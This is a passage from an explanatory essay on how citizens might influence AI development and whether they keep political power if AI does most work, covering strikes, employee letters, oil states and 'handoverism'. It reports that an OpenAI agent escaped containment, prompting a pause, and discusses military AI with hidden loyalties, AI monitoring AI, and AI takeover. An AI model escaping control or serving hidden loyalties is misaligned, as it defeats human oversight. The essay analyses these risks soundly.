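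Speed is a harder problem, because a good assembly takes months to organise and companies may release several new models in that time. Citizens could instead set limits in advance, such as a level of risk that no company may exceed, and let a regulator apply them to each new model. Parliaments already regulate medicines this way, without voting on every drug. Limits set in advance would only work for dangers that somebody had foreseen.

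The complaint about unrepresentative samples is the easiest to answer, at least within one country. Organisers can choose people by lot, as they do for citizens' assemblies, and pay them to attend. The companies' larger exercises reached many people by giving up control over who took part. For most purposes, 1,000 well-chosen people are better evidence of what a country wants than 80,000 volunteers. The objection still has some force for a global assembly, because no one has a complete list of the world's population to draw from.

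People may also decline to take part because they expect nothing to come of it. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 49% said a main barrier to having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. More consultations that change nothing would probably confirm that belief.

### Strikes, boycotts and protests

Hollywood's writers got binding rules on AI through a strike. About 11,500 film and television writers stopped work for 148 days from May 2, 2023, partly because they feared that studios would use AI to replace them or cut their pay. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios can't treat AI as a writer, use its output to reduce a writer's credit, or require writers to use it. Studios must also disclose when material they give writers came from AI. The two sides did not settle whether anyone may train AI on the writers' scripts.

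The writers' contract gave them the strongest kind of say, because it binds the studios even when they would prefer otherwise. The writers were able to win it because the studios needed scripts and couldn't get enough elsewhere. But the contract only covers how one group of employers uses AI. It doesn't restrict the companies that build the models, and people outside the union had no vote on it. Other workers who are well organised and hard to replace could probably win similar terms, which would influence AI's direction one industry at a time.

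Customers have less power than writers do, because the people who most want AI to slow down buy the least of it. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, about 6% used AI every day both at work and at home, and they were much less likely than others to want its development slowed or stopped. Somebody who never uses a chatbot can't hurt a company by boycotting it, and an employee whose firm has bought an AI system may be unable to avoid using it.

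A boycott of one AI company can affect how it behaves, because customers can easily switch to a rival. But it does little to slow the industry, since the rival will spend their money on AI too. Boycotts therefore work better for punishing a particular decision, such as a breach of privacy, than for changing the pace of development.

Protesters don't need to be customers, but they need somebody with power to respond. Austrians demonstrated against a nuclear plant before a referendum that could stop it, and Shurcliff's campaign against the supersonic airliner targeted a Congress that was funding it. The people who marched in London in November 2026 had no upcoming vote on whether companies may build superintelligence. Their march could still matter if it persuades politicians to hold such a vote or pass a law, but either would take much longer than it takes a company to train its next model.

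### Employees, and the pause of September 2026

An AI company's own employees may be best placed to press it. In July 2026, AI employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Companies find such employees harder to ignore than a letter, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and competitors want to hire them. Employees also learn about dangers before outsiders do.

There is better evidence that employees influenced a smaller decision. Brockman dropped his donation to the industry's super PAC after OpenAI's staff objected. Ohio residents who objected to the same political network had no such access to him. But employees aren't a substitute for the public, because they are few, most are well paid, and many would lose money if their company slowed down. A researcher at OpenAI may share the public's worries about safety but have little reason to worry about electricity bills or clerical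 jobs.

OpenAI's pause in September came within about two months after the letter, but the more immediate cause was the escape of one of the company's AI agents. A company has its own reasons to stop a system it can't contain, including the damage it might do to customers and the risk of lawsuits. The letter may have made managers readier to stop, but the timing doesn't establish that.

The public's part in the pause is even harder to find. No law required it, and nobody had demanded it through a consultation or a strike. Public opinion could have mattered indirectly. An election was weeks away, most Americans wanted safety rules even if they slowed progress, and members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence the same month. A company that carried on after such an incident would have risked stricter laws. That risk may have influenced the decision, but the pause itself doesn't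 show whether it did.

OpenAI's pause was a response to a failure, and the company kept the power to decide when to resume. Public influence would be clearer if opposition from ordinary people led a company to stop work on a model that worked as intended.

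## Would citizens keep their influence if AI did most of the work?

Hollywood's writers won their contract because the studios couldn't do without them. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would cost the studios little. Some researchers fear that citizens as a whole could lose their influence in the same way. Their argument assumes that AI can replace most human work, which is disputed, but the argument matters to anyone who thinks AI will change society as much as industrialisation did.

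### What governments need people for

Rulers have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and have had to offer them something in return, such as schools, legal rights and eventually votes. If AI did the work, generated the profits that governments tax and guarded the state, rulers would need people much less, and people would have less to bargain with.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this case at length. It argues that people influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because little gets done unless they take part. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had to invest in public education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to workers for over a century, and household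 spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies therefore mostly make things that ordinary people want. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, companies would have much less reason to make those things.

Competition could cost citizens their influence without any AI system rebelling, as in the future Dean Ball describes. The winning companies could then spend some of their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them and draft their laws, and voters would find the results hard to follow or criticise. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than today but no longer direct the economy. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

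*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a weakness, because people still have influence at the start and could use it to interrupt the process, as American voters tried to do with data centres. But *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the pressures reinforce one another, so a government that wanted to protect workers would face lobbying from companies and competition from other countries at the same time.

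The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) adds in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that if a country depended on a few companies' AI systems, those companies could threaten to withdraw them, as workers now threaten to strike. Carvalho presents this scenario as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

### Why did elites share the vote?

Britain extended the vote to more men in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes on the rich later rose. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich agreed to share the vote because they feared a revolution and had no other believable way to promise the poor a share of the country's wealth.

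An example with invented figures shows how their model works. Suppose a country has 90 poor people who earn 5 a year each and 10 rich people who earn 55 each. The government can tax income at up to 40%, because at higher rates people hide their income, and it divides the money equally among everyone. A revolution would destroy 46% of the economy, and the poor would divide the rest.

| What happens | Each poor person gets | Each rich person gets |
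| --- | --- | --- |
| The rich rule and share nothing | 5 | 55 |
| The poor can vote, and set a 40% tax | 7 | 37 |
| The poor revolt | 6 | 0 |

Sharing costs each rich person 18 a year, while a revolution would cost 55, so the rich prefer to share. They would rather keep power and pay the tax only when a revolt was likely. But suppose the poor are organised enough to revolt only one year in ten. Under that arrangement they would get 7 in that year and 5 in the others, an average of 5.2, which is less than the 6 they would get by revolting while they had the chance. The vote prevents a revolution because it lets the poor set the tax in quiet years too.

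If the poor could threaten a revolt in nine years out of ten, they would average 6.8 without the vote, and the rich could stay in power by paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why 19th-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

British history broadly fits the model. On a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 1 means that one person has all of it, inequality in England and Wales rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901. Taxes grew from about 8% of national output in 1867 to 19% in 1927. But inequality fell partly because more workers had become skilled. The rich may also have extended the vote because their values changed, rival factions wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably played a part, especially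 in votes for women, but they think poor men got the vote mainly because of the threat of revolution.

AI could affect this bargain in two opposite ways. If it took over the poor's work and their earnings fell from 5 to 1, revolution would become more tempting to them. But if AI also ran the police and the army so well that a revolt was bound to fail, the rich in the model would have no reason to share. Citizens' influence may therefore depend more on who controls the police and the army than on who does the work.

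The model is better evidence about how people win the vote than about whether they keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, because excluding voters becomes hard after they have formed parties. They acknowledge that coups happen but leave them out of this model. The model therefore applies most directly to countries such as China, where people can't vote out their government and might lose the other means of pressing it to share power.

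### An army without soldiers

Governments have needed soldiers and police officers to obey them, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but their forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

A group that commanded automated weapons and surveillance would need far fewer accomplices to seize power, and it might identify protest organisers before anyone reached the street. Such a seizure could be sudden, unlike the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues mainly describe. It could also happen long before AI did most of the work, since it would require automating only the armed forces, police and intelligence services.

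Automation wouldn't necessarily make a coup easier. Engineers could build a military AI system to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. But if they built it to obey one person, or gave it a loyalty hidden from its official owners, the check that soldiers provide by refusing such orders would be gone. The risk would depend largely on who could give the system orders and whether anyone outside the chain of command could inspect it.

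### What happened in oil states

Countries that live on oil revenue provide the closest real test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's money. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and many believe in a "resource curse", in which governments with oil money neglect their citizens. Some writers now warn of an "intelligence curse", in which a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have little financial reason to educate people or help them find work. AI might be worse than oil in this respect, because it doesn't run out and could eventually do the jobs that an oil industry still gives to people.

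Researchers dispute the evidence for the political half of the resource curse. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), had already challenged the studies behind that view. They argued that most of these studies compared different countries, which may be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. They instead followed each country over time and found no systematic tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian.

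Their data cover 1800 to 2006, as Andersen and Ross note in a response. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until governments took control of their oil industries, in many cases during the 1970s, so we may learn little from the earlier decades about rulers who live on oil money. Even if Ross is right that oil helps dictators survive, that doesn't show that it destroys democracies.

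Rulers with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, which fits the Acemoglu and Robinson model. But Omanis still couldn't vote their sultan out, so a government can look after people without giving them a say.

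Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a capable civil service. It has since saved over $1.7 trillion in a national fund, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. In *Natural Resources* (2011), Van der Ploeg names Botswana as another success. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

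These cases suggest that established democracies could survive large profits from AI. But Norway gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so its example can't show what would happen to a democracy that needed neither.

### Could people keep power without working?

Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. That is good evidence that voters don't have to be economically useful to have influence. But pensioners are a minority who worked earlier in their lives, and younger people defend pensions partly because they expect to need them. Carvalho adds that industrial countries created pensions and other parts of the welfare state to prevent socialist revolutions. Pensioners may therefore still benefit from the bargaining power that workers had a century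 ago.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that if everyone lived on payments from the state, the government would have power over the voters who are supposed to control it. But pensioners already depend on such payments and still vote against governments that threaten to cut them. Losing tax revenue would be a larger problem. If the change took decades, parliaments could gradually replace taxes on wages with taxes on AI profits. If wages collapsed within a few years, governments would lose much of their income before they had a replacement. Taxes on companies made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Governments would then have to negotiate with AI companies when they most needed the companies' money.

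Rights can also outlast the reasons people gained them. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because people argued that anyone old enough to be conscripted was old enough to vote. The government stopped conscripting people two years later, but 18-year-olds can still vote. The government still needed their work and taxes, though, so the example shows only that a right can survive the loss of one of the reasons for it.

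Constitutions might protect the right to vote quite well even during a rapid change, because they are slow and difficult to amend. They would help less with problems their drafters didn't foresee. A guarantee of regular elections doesn't stop officials from following AI advice that nobody else understands, and a court might take years to decide whether this is allowed.

AI might also strengthen citizens. A resident fighting a data centre could use it to read thousands of pages of planning documents, and a campaign group could use it to find suspicious payments in a city's accounts. But officials could use the same technology to watch the campaigners, and the campaigners would be renting their tools from companies they might want to restrain. This hope is the most vulnerable to rapid change, because developers have each new system before the public does and governments can usually afford more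 computing power than campaign groups can. Slower change would give cheap models time to catch up with the newest systems.

### Acting before the effects are known

If AI weakens people's bargaining power, their influence will be greatest before that happens, when they also know least about AI's effects. This is a harsher form of Collingridge's dilemma, because people who wait for clear evidence might no longer have the power to act on it.

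A bad rule can do harm for decades, so voters have reason to be selective about early restrictions. They could start with measures that protect their ability to act later and would do little harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. For example, a law could require that humans remain in command of police and military forces. Parliament could also pass a tax on AI profits that starts low and rises automatically if wages fall as a share of national income.

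Governments would need to know whether influence was shifting. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major company decisions are made mostly by AI. But companies would have to reveal much of this themselves. The researchers also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of influence they describe.

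Protecting people through the government is also risky because they then depend more on it staying democratic. If Norway is a guide, the quality of a country's institutions before the money arrives matters a great deal. So even people who are unsure about AI have a reason to deal with ordinary problems such as corruption and weak courts now.

### Handing over on purpose

In November 2026, people in the technology industry began to argue publicly about "handoverism", the idea that humanity should deliberately give control of its future to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he thought it better than everyone dying. Teslo's impression that such views are common in San Francisco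 is based on only three weeks there, not on a survey.

Teslo quotes an essay by Scott Alexander that describes several versions of a handover. He seems to favour the fifth, "God", in which people let an AI take charge once they are satisfied that it fully shares their aims. He writes that he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI fully shares people's aims. Even a small chance of error would matter, because voters can remove a disappointing government at the next election but might be unable to remove an AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, would prefer billions of AI systems working for eight billion people to one or two running the world.

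Later that month, Axios reported that executives at other companies were criticising Anthropic over the view, said to be common among its staff, that people should let superintelligent systems make some decisions. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to attribute this view to him. He noted that supporters of autocracy have always promised faster or better decisions, and wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He would rather use AI to help citizens find common ground and settle conflicts.

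Amodei also distinguishes AI that governs from AI that does particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is sensible for any single job, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose control as AI takes over thousands of such jobs, without ever deciding to let AI govern.

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such powerful AI at all. Amodei told CBS in September that he was open to some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, but thought it would take years to arrange. If he is also right about how fast AI is advancing, companies could build the systems before that oversight exists.

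Other people in the industry reject a handover of control to AI but haven't worked out how to avoid one. *Being Against Handoverism*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes a proposal from Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, to keep people in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Barak thinks this would fail unless somebody capped the current rate of progress, and he doesn't know of a good way to do that. The post concludes that every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. It also quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who thinks the organisations that embrace AI most fully have done best. If that continues, competition could bring about a handover even if most people oppose it.

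In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, published in Time on December 1, Marshall (2026) warned that machines could soon take over key decisions across the world. A majority could in principle vote to let them, but a later majority could reverse that decision only if people still controlled the systems that ran the economy, the police and the army.
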